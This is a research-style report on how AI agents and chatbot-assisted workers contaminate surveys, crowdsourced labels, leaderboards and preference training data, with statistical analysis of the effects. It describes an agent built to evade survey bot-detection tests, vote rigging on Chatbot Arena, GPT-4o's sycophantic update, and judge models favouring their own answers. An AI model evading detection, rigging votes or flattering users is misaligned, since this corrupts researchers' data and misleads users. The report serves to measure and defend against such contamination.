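| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

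The last column shows how many people failed a test, which is not the same as the number of agents. The people in the first row took the survey in front of a research assistant. Someone at home may look up an answer, paste in text from elsewhere or ask a chatbot to write one reply, and any of these could make them fail a test. On Prolific, 12 of 200 people failed, and the difference from the in-person group could easily be due to chance. People on the other six platforms did significantly worse than the in-person group, but this doesn't prove that agents were the cause.

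In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) conclude that the results confirm significant penetration by AI bots on all seven platforms. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, particularly for Prolific. Psychologists have overestimated the role of bots before. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper attributed less than 3% of the answers in one sample to people and the rest to bots. Later papers attributed most poor answers of this kind to people.

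The tests could also have missed some agents. Zhang and colleagues invited outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what the survey contained. They never caught a seventh, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on them. But each run took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so nobody would make money that way at present. The cost is likely to become less of a deterrent as AI gets cheaper, and it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to change a result and didn't care about the payment.

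### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the best-known figures count people who have ever used AI, which is a poor guide to how many answers it wrote. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which roughly a third had used a language model for open-ended questions. Fewer than 10% used one very often, so AI probably writes less than a third of such answers.

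Other figures come from tasks that are unusually easy to hand over to AI. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first widely cited estimate, that workers used AI for 33% to 46% of their answers. The estimate is based on 46 summaries of medical abstracts, which 44 MTurk workers wrote for $1 each. The researchers chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. Because there were so few summaries, the uncertainty range for the estimate is about 20% to 61%. The study was a good early warning, but it doesn't show how often people use AI on rating scales.

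The measure can also count people who didn't use AI. In a pilot study for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, the 2026 version of the paper by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question. Some were probably using a chatbot, but others may have been looking up a word or moving their own text.

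The type of task could reconcile several of the Prolific results, because a low overall rate of AI help can go with a much higher rate in studies that ask people to write. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT help with free text in 0.57% of all submissions, but many studies contain no open questions. If, hypothetically, one study in ten had them, the rate within those studies would be 5.7%. That is close to the 4.4% that Westwood and Frederick used in their reply. It is also compatible with the results of Xu and Malkin (2026), whose paper *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports AI help in under 10% of cases on Prolific.

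On MTurk, Xu and Malkin found AI help in over 80% of cases, but no participant on any platform used a browser agent. This difference may explain why the other two studies disagree about MTurk. Gordon's detector looked mainly for signs of an automated browser, which a person copying from a chatbot would not produce. The seven-platform study's typing test could catch such a person, and it accounts for 37 of the 41 MTurk respondents who failed. MTurk's main problem in 2026 may therefore have been people using chatbots rather than browser agents. Small samples and different ways of choosing workers could also explain the disagreement. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July, so its figures will matter less.

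Together, the studies suggest that agents complete at most about 1% of surveys on the more careful platforms. People use chatbots to help with a similar share of submissions on those platforms, and with several times that share when they have to write. These rates could change quickly. The ChatGPT histories end in February 2026, and agents have become more capable since.

### What researchers have noticed

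Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers, most of whom worked on language technology, about their experience between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had seen AI-generated ones at least once. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that were AI-generated.

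Most relied on their own judgement to recognise AI answers, usually noticing a familiar writing style or a worker who finished suspiciously fast. Only five used detection software. They may therefore have mistaken some human answers for AI ones and missed many AI answers. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of such studies, 60% had seen AI answers, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

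Of the 44 researchers, 25 removed the AI answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without treating them any differently. Thirteen took no action against the workers. This matters for AI development because 58 of the 100 experienced researchers had used online workers to evaluate the output of AI models, and 38 had used them to collect training data. Some AI answers have probably ended up in datasets that their users believe contain only human answers. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed said that they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

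### What nobody has counted in these studies

None of the studies described here gives a separate figure for AI agents that rate products, fill in feedback forms, vote on public leaderboards or compare chatbot answers for a data vendor, and the rates from paid surveys are a poor substitute. Tchernichovski and Jacoby name Amazon, Spotify, eBay and Airbnb as places where agents could influence feedback, either for individual users or to sway a market, but give no figures.

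Unlike surveys, feedback forms usually don't pay, so people who use an agent to fill them in do so mainly for convenience. The agent may already be on the website doing something else for them. Many forms also don't check identity. Some companies could easily measure part of the problem. For example, ServiceNow's software drafts survey answers for people to accept, so an organisation that uses it could count how many they accept unchanged.

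AI use is probably more common in paid comparisons of chatbot answers than in the average survey. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more likely in studies that took longer or paid more, and among people who used ChatGPT more. Comparing two long answers takes time, and the text is easy to paste into another chatbot. The 1% figure from Prolific therefore may not apply to preference data that a developer collects under contract.

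Existing checks are also poorly suited to these tasks. Prolific offers AI TaskBuilder for tasks that help train and evaluate AI. Haycraft Mee lists Prolific's check for AI-written text as available in AI TaskBuilder, but its check for agents as available only in three outside survey tools. The text check works only on free text, so according to that list, neither check would cover a worker who only chooses between answers A and B.

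An experiment due to end on December 31, 2026 may provide better evidence on labelling work. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered study of about 3,000 Prolific participants, plus comparison samples from other platforms. Each person answers opinion questions, writes summaries and labels data, so the researchers can compare AI use across these tasks. They also randomly vary pay, bonuses and penalties for using AI, which should show how much of the AI use is due to money. The registered plan doesn't include customer feedback forms or leaderboard votes, and the researchers recruit from survey platforms rather than from the workers that data vendors employ.

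## How far can a small share of AI answers move an average or a ranking?

In the best data so far, about 1% of submissions on a careful survey platform involved AI help. Whether a share like that matters depends on how far the AI answers are from the ones people would have given and how small a difference researchers need to detect.

Let ε be the AI share, H the average answer people would have given, and Δ the average gap between the AI answers and theirs. The average of the whole dataset is then

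(1 − ε) × H + ε × (H + Δ) = H + εΔ

The error in the average is εΔ, the AI share multiplied by the gap between the average AI answer and the average human answer. It doesn't depend on the number of answers, so collecting more data with the same AI share doesn't reduce it. More data does reduce sampling error, which comes from asking some people instead of everyone. The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number.

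Suppose ε is 1% and Δ is half a standard deviation, somewhat more than the typical error of the digital twins in Peng's mega-study. The AI answers then shift the average by 0.005 standard deviations. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a normal 95% confidence interval contains the average of the answers people would have given.

| Answers | Standard error | Shift from AI answers | Real coverage of a "95%" interval |
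|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 95% |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 83% |
| 400,000 | 0.0016 | 0.005 | 11% |
| 4 million | 0.0005 | 0.005 | almost 0% |

If 1% of the answers to a survey come from AI agents, the error they add to the average is hard to notice in a survey of 400 people because random sampling error is much larger. Sampling error shrinks as the number of answers grows, so the two errors are equal at 40,000 answers, and in a dataset of millions the AI answers cause nearly all of the error. If the AI share is 10%, the two errors are equal at only 400 answers.

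The largest error in an average can still be too small to matter. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of two points, an error of 0.005 standard deviations is a hundredth of a point. A company that wants to know whether its customers are happy can ignore an error that small. It matters when someone uses millions of answers to detect tiny differences, which is usually why they collected so many.

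The share of AI answers limits how far they can move a percentage. If 1% of answers come from AI, they can't change the measured percentage of people who say yes by more than one point, even if all of them are yes. A 1% share therefore can't overturn a ten-point lead, but it might overturn a lead of half a point.

### When the error cancels, and when it grows

Many uses of feedback compare two averages, such as the ratings of an old and a new version of a product. If both have the same share of AI answers and those answers are off by the same amount, the errors cancel, but they don't if the share changes. Suppose people rate a help desk 4.0 out of 5 on average, and AI-drafted answers average 4.6. If the share of AI-drafted answers goes from zero to 30% over a year, the average rises to 4.18, even though the service hasn't improved.

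The error in a group's average also depends on the AI share within that group. If AI answers make up 1% of a survey but are all recorded under a group that makes up 5% of the respondents, they are a fifth of that group's answers. With Δ at half a standard deviation, the group's average would be off by 0.1 standard deviations, twenty times the error in the overall average. Sehgal's finding that 5% of workers made nearly two-thirds of the AI-assisted submissions suggests that AI answers can be this concentrated, at least across workers.

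AI answers may also reduce the total error when they stand in for people who would not otherwise have responded. Suppose one customer in five fills in a form, giving an average of 3.5, and the rest would have given an average of 4.2. The true average is 4.06, so the forms alone are 0.56 too low. If AI drafts answers for everyone else and those average 4.4, which is 0.2 too high, the overall average becomes 4.22 and the error falls to 0.16. Surveys accept human proxies for much the same reason. The error falls in this example because the drafts are closer to the missing answers than the existing answers are, and a company can only find out whether that is true by asking some of the customers who did not respond.

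### Three published cases

Few researchers have measured both the share of AI answers and the gap between them and human ones. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) come close to doing so in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. They recorded keystrokes in three studies with 928 Prolific participants and looked for people who had pasted text or typed too little to have written their answers. About 9% submitted answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. A gap that large would have raised the average score by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is as large as the standard error in a study of about 55 people.

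Asher and colleagues also simulated what undetected cheating does to an experiment. As Sehgal and colleagues summarise it, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations fell to 0.36 at an AI share of 10%. The formula gives exactly this if the treatment has no effect on the AI answers:

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36

That assumption is reasonable when someone pastes a question into a chatbot without the material the experiment is testing, but it is less safe when an agent reads everything. GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments well, so an agent might show the effect the researchers hope for, or exaggerate it. If the effect among AI answers were 0.80, the measured effect would rise to 0.44.

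A smaller effect also requires a larger study. The number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a 10% smaller effect requires about 23% more participants (1 / 0.9² ≈ 1.23). Asher and colleagues report an increase of up to 30%. The rest of that increase could come from AI answers spreading out the scores, which also makes an effect harder to detect.

In the second simulation, from a letter in PNAS, Westwood and Frederick projected that an AI share of 4.4% would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points, according to Sehgal and colleagues. A shift that large requires a gap of about 52 points between AI and human answers (2.3 / 0.044). If 48% of people said yes, for example, all of the AI answers would have to be yes. The projection is therefore close to the worst case for an evenly divided question, and most questions would move less.

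Rothschild and colleagues also dispute the 4.4% figure. They argue that Westwood and Frederick seem not to have used established methods for discouraging and catching AI help before calculating the rate, so a typical researcher would see a lower one. If the AI share were 1%, the same gap would shift the result by about half a point, and the effect in Asher's simulation would fall from 0.40 to 0.396.

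In the seven-platform study by Zhang and colleagues, respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among in-person respondents. After the researchers removed the 41% of MTurk respondents who had failed a test for AI, the MTurk average fell to 1.22. The removed answers must have averaged about 3.9, so Δ was about 2.7 and εΔ about 1.1.

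This shift is large, but so was the AI share. The question was also unusual, because people who use AI to answer surveys presumably find doing so more acceptable than other people do. Some of the answers that Zhang and colleagues removed may therefore have been real people's honest opinions. This is the same selection problem that appears in the research on proxies. Across all seven platforms and the in-person group, respondents who failed a test averaged 2.47 and those who passed averaged 1.04. On a platform where 6% failed, a gap of that size would move the average by only 0.09.

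### Choices between two responses

Most preference data for AI models are choices between two responses, and here a small shift can reverse the result. Suppose 45% of people prefer response A and 80% of AI raters do, perhaps because A is longer and has tidier headings. The overall share that prefers A is 0.45 + 0.35ε. It reaches one half when

ε = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 14%

Above that, A wins although most people prefer B. The AI share needed to reverse a majority depends mainly on how divided people are.

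| People who prefer A | AI share that reverses the result, if 80% of AI raters prefer A | If all AI raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 49% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 45% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 25% | 17% |

If AI agents give 1% of the answers, they can change which of two responses wins only when people are almost evenly split between them. The winner of such a near-tie may not matter much, but if AI raters lean the same way on many near-ties, for instance always towards the longer response, the errors form a pattern.

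*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends that researchers test how sensitive their conclusions are to AI answers. For a choice between two responses, researchers can divide the result's distance from 50% by the largest plausible gap between AI and human raters, then check whether the AI share could be that high. The same paper warns that AI answers can compress extreme attitudes. By the same formula, if 10% of people give the lowest possible rating and AI never does, an AI share of 20% reduces the share of lowest ratings to 8%.

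### Ten judges who make the same mistakes

Because AI raters share many of their mistakes, ten of them provide less information than ten independent raters would. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent raters who would provide as much information as the real ones. If n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then

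effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from adding up the raters' errors. If each rater's error has variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n when the errors are uncorrelated. When each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared error raises the variance to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Ten raters therefore count as ten independent raters when ρ is 0, but as only one when ρ is 1. Between those values, the effective size can't exceed 1/ρ, however many raters there are. For example, a thousand raters with a correlation of 0.2 count as about five independent raters.

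*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this calculation to nine AI models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong when it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

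All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items. If they had made mistakes independently, that would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the human majority 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. In two further tests of reading and reasoning, the best single model beat the panel.

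These were mostly questions about meaning, which have better-defined answers than questions of taste, but Kohli also found an effective size of about 2.0 on a set of paired chatbot responses. People share errors too, for example when an item is misleading. The effective size for people on the three language tasks was between 4.0 and 5.8, so they were less independent than the ideal but about twice as independent as the models.

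Using more varied models helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight AI judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agreed. The researchers had predicted that models of the same family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors, but family and prompt style did not generally explain the shared errors. On one preference dataset, models of the same family made clearly more similar errors, but the ten judges there were still worth only 3.4 independent ones.

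### Agreement between AI raters and people

A developer may take agreement among raters as a sign that the labels are good. For *TaP*, a paper on generating preference data automatically, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students and six AI models compare 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts. The averages below come from the agreement rates they report for each pair of raters.

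| Raters | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77% to 80% | 78% |
| A person and an AI model | 74% to 90% | 83% |
| Two AI models | 90% to 96% | 93% |

Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The claim has some support, because the models agreed with a person more often than another person did. A model can do that by usually picking what most people would pick, just as the majority's choice predicted patients' wishes better than their companions did. But the models agreed with each other much more than with people, so they must have shared something that the people did not. Agreement rates can't show how much of this was error, since some pairs have an obvious winner. Three students are also too few to represent people in general.

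Even a small share of AI ratings can make an average much less precise if the AI raters tend to make the same errors. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 10,000 ratings (5%) come from AI, and the AI raters' errors correlate at 0.2 while people's errors are independent. Every rating has its own random error, but the AI ratings also have an error in common. The dataset's average is then only about as precise as an average of 1,670 independent ratings.

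The effective sample size calculation agrees with εΔ. A correlation of 0.2 means that the AI raters share an error on any given question, typically of √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations. If they give 5% of the ratings, that error moves the average by about 0.022, more than twice the standard error of 0.01 that a researcher would calculate for 10,000 ratings. εΔ is more useful when someone knows which way the AI raters lean, and effective sample size is more useful when they know only that the raters lean the same way.

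### How few votes decide a leaderboard

A small share of AI answers can change a leaderboard more easily than an average, because the top models are often nearly tied and only their order counts. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding the few votes that most affect a ranking, then removed those votes and recalculated the scores. The table shows how many votes they had to remove before a different model came first.

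| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

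The figure of two votes out of 57,477 describes the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. The two leaders were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart, so swapping them would hardly have mattered to anyone choosing a model. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in a ranking of the NBA.

In each of the two decisive votes, the second-place GPT-4 version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Surprising results have the strongest effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If a strong model is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, one loss to it cancels out 19 wins against it.

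Even AI agents with no preference could disturb a ranking. An agent that clicks at random picks each model half the time. If 10% of votes were random, the expected win rate of a model that people prefer to a weak opponent 95% of the time would fall to 90.5%, while that of a model people prefer 55% of the time would fall only to 54.5%. A model that happened to face many weak opponents would therefore lose more ground than one that mostly faced its equals. This may partly explain a result by Zhao and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues describe, that replacing 10% of the votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places.

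Agents with a preference need fewer votes. If people choose model A over model B 50.2% of the time and AI agents choose B 60% of the time, an AI share of 2% is enough to produce a tie. Someone who wants to promote a particular model can have a much larger effect by voting only in its matches and always for it. According to Huang and colleagues, Min, Pang and others showed that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena. Hiding the models' names does not prevent this, because an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers.

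MT-bench was the only AI leaderboard in the study that withstood the removal of 1% of its votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions explain this. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and its top two came from different companies. A wide gap between the leaders would make any ranking harder to change, regardless of who judged. Rankings by AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings by people.

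### What leaderboard operators can do

Chiang, Angelopoulos and Stoica, who have been involved in running Chatbot Arena and helped write the paper that introduced it, were among the researchers who showed that attackers could identify models and vote for a favourite. The team proposed requiring voters to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and looking for malicious voting patterns. These measures make it harder to cast hundreds of rigged votes. They are less useful against ordinary users who occasionally let an agent vote, since every account is real and none votes suspiciously often.

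Arena has also published a ranking based on confidence intervals, which treats models as tied when their scores are too close to separate. This is a sensible response to near-ties, although Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model still lost its place as sole leader after they removed a few votes. Confidence intervals also can't reveal a bias that AI voters share, because they measure how much the scores would vary if the site collected similar votes again, and a new set of votes with the same AI share would have the same bias. Collecting more votes makes the intervals narrower but doesn't remove the bias from the scores.

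Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and checking the quality of votes more closely. Asking about confidence would help with people who barely care which answer wins, but an AI agent can report high confidence as easily as it can vote.

### Testing an AI judge against labels that AI helped to write

Developers test an AI judge by comparing its choices with human ones. If AI supplied some of the "human" choices, part of the judge's score measures agreement with another AI model or with itself.

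Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be. They hired 410 people through Prolific to label quotes from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York, with themes from a list. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from an AI model that they could accept or ignore. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

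The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, an open-weight model, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same test.

The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in four of the 200 New York quotes when people worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, so a health department reading the assisted labels would have got a different picture of why people chose to be vaccinated. People who were told that the suggestions came from AI still accepted most of them, and took no less time than people working alone. They might have accepted the suggestions because they were good, in which case the assisted labels would be the better standard.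 The task was difficult, and people who worked alone often disagreed with each other.

The assisted labellers saw suggestions for every quote, so the increase from 0.47 to 0.79 is the effect of AI influencing the whole dataset. A smaller AI share has a smaller effect. If AI supplies a share ε of the choices, and a judge agrees with real human choices at a rate a and with AI-supplied choices at a rate b, the measured agreement is a + ε(b − a). With the average rates from Jin's study, 83% and 93%, an AI share of 10% would raise the judge's measured agreement by one percentage point, and a share of 1% would raise it by a tenth of a point.

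Comparing two judges is riskier. Suppose judge X agrees with people 80% of the time and judge Y 81%, but X is the model that some raters secretly use. X agrees with the AI-supplied choices 98% of the time and Y 90%. Once the AI share exceeds about 11%, X appears to be the better judge:

0.80 + 0.18ε = 0.81 + 0.09ε, so ε ≈ 11%

A developer can't avoid the problem just by testing a different model from the one the raters use. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.62 when they scored it against GPT-4's labels instead of people's. The two models come from different companies, but they agreed with each other more than either did with the people who had worked alone.

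## What does a model learn from preference data that AI partly supplied?

AI labels in a preference dataset can pass the labeling model's biases on to a model trained on that data. For example, the labeling model may consistently favor longer answers, regardless of quality. Whether the new model acquires such a bias depends less on how many AI labels are wrong than on whether they are wrong in the same direction.

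### From a label to a behaviour

The labels determine the reward model's scores, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the labelled pairs for the same purpose, a method called direct preference optimisation.

During this training, developers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, give the standard formula for the best model under such a penalty. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are

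odds = e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model move further. With β at 0.1, a score gap of only 0.1 makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, and a gap of 0.5 makes it about 150 times as likely. Training can therefore turn a slight preference in the data into a strong habit.

Random errors in the labels do little damage. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, which gives a score gap of 1.10. If 10% of the labels come from AI agents that click at random, A's share falls to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97. The trained model's odds of giving A fall from about 59,000 to 1 to about 16,000 to 1, a difference that no user would notice. Random clicks don't teach the model a new preference, but they waste labels and, in a small dataset, make a weak preference harder to detect.

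Consistent errors can teach the model a preference that people don't have. Suppose people don't care about length and choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time, while AI raters choose it 80% of the time. With β still at 0.1, the formula gives these results.

| AI share | Labels favouring the longer answer | Score gap | How often the trained model gives the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
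| 0% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 0.012 | 53% |
| 5% | 51.5% | 0.060 | 65% |
| 10% | 53% | 0.120 | 77% |
| 20% | 56% | 0.241 | 92% |

With an AI share of 20%, the trained model gives the longer answer more often than the AI raters chose it. The example is close to a worst case because it assumes that people are indifferent, the reward model learns the gap exactly, and the developer trains the model to the optimum. If 60% of people preferred the shorter answer, it would still win most comparisons at an AI share of 10%, and the trained model would usually give it.

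A lean of 0.3 points, as in the 1% row, is also hard to distinguish from chance, because it exceeds twice the standard error only after about 110,000 relevant comparisons. In a smaller dataset, chance could easily produce a larger lean in the human labels. At the AI shares measured on careful survey platforms, AI tastes are therefore mainly a concern for very large datasets and for features that people have no strong view about.

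### Ratings that changed a deployed model

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that product ratings can help change a model that millions of people use. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. A slight lean of this kind, repeated over many ratings, amounts to a consistent preference. People gave these ratings, so the case is evidence about how a preference spreads from ratings to a model, not about the effect of ratings supplied by AI.

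Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reaction.

That trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If these ratings favour agreeable answers, they do so in both the training and the trial, so the trial can't reveal the problem. The same would happen if AI agents supplied some of the ratings in both. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

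### Do AI judges prefer longer answers?

The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer answers is contradictory. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice was at most about 0.01 for every judge, so by that measure the bias toward longer answers has almost disappeared.

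Other study designs find a strong preference for longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from American doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. However, a longer medical answer may cover more of what a doctor needs to know, and completeness was one of the judging criteria.

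Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of quality by adding words that contribute nothing. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test that added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to some answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, preferred the padded version every time. It also always preferred a formatted answer to the same answer without formatting. But when the padding was obvious filler, it marked the answer down. The model seems to prefer the appearance of substance, which a word count would not measure well.

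AI judges also differ in how they treat longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama models favoured expanded answers, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was about neutral. All of them usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short. Whether a partly AI-labelled dataset pushes a model towards longer answers therefore depends on which judge supplied the labels. A developer who doesn't know about the AI labels can't know which judge that was.

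### Position, and why it matters less for training

Many judges favour an answer in a particular position, either first or second. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the rate at which a judge chose the first answer differed from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 points (Qwen 3 8B). In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), the weaker judges were less stable, changing their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

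Repeating a test doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave very consistent verdicts when Norman and colleagues reran the same comparisons, yet both had a strong position bias.

Position bias, a preference for the answer shown first, can make an individual verdict wrong, but it does little to teach a model bad habits if the answers are shown in random order. The bias then favours no particular kind of answer, so it affects the reward model in the same way as random clicks. By contrast, a preference for longer answers can teach a model to write longer ones.

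### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Ansari and colleagues found that all eight of their models favored their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked them. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the judges are compared on the same answers, a model can't appear biased just because it writes good ones.

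The judges preferred their own answers even though they didn't see who had written each one, and telling them made the preference slightly weaker. Removing the list of criteria made no clear difference. In a second test, on simulated conversations between doctors and patients, the effect was about half as large. Ansari and colleagues have not finished checking the rankings against doctors' own, so the preference is clearer than its effect on medical quality.

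Models also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and did not have any model judge its own answers. Over 9,312 judgments, an answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families.

Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. On average, each word fragment in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judges as in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

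Earlier studies probably exaggerated self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may vote for its own bad answer because the question is too hard for it, and might have voted for another model's bad answer too. They reran four earlier studies, replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average 39% chance of winning, only 7 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers by other models.

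For training, whether an AI judge repeats a mistake matters more than why it makes it. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may give that dose in its own answers and mark it correct in answers from others. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to score the wrong dose highly, even though the judge isn't favouring its own answers.

The effect on a new model also depends on who is training it. If raters at a data vendor secretly consult ChatGPT, a competitor's model could drift towards ChatGPT's style, and an OpenAI model could become more like its predecessors.

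### Training on AI labels instead of human ones

In all the training comparisons described here, the researchers knew which labels came from a model. AI labels often worked well. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), researchers trained models on human or AI feedback for three text-generation tasks, then asked people to compare the results. People preferred the two kinds of model at similar rates. AI feedback helped even when it came from a model identical to the one being trained, so the gain didn't come from copying a more capable model.

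These models are old and the tasks fairly simple, but later work suggests the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost. It also warns that a biased judge can distort what the model learns. Both can be true because people may like two models equally even if one writes longer or more uniform answers.

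A consistent AI preference remains in the data even when some human labels are mixed in. Suppose people choose the longer answer 50% of the time and an AI judge chooses it 70% of the time. In a dataset with 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels, the longer answer wins 68% of the comparisons, which is hardly better than the 70% from the AI judge alone.

Xia and colleagues propose using the human labels to measure the bias instead. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, and its labels favour the longer answer by 20 points more than theirs do. The developer subtracts this gap from the AI results, so 70% becomes 50%. The real method corrects the penalty that training minimises rather than a single percentage, and it allows for differences between the pairs that people labelled and those that AI labelled. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it did better than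 mixing the labels and came close to training on human labels alone.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Another approach asks people to judge only the comparisons that AI is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, developed at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles.

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
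3. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Where it disagrees or is unsure, the label is more likely to be wrong.
4. People correct labels from the doubtful end of the ranking. The method reverses some of the most contradictory ones without asking anyone.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the corrected labels and the most trustworthy AI ones, and repeat the process.

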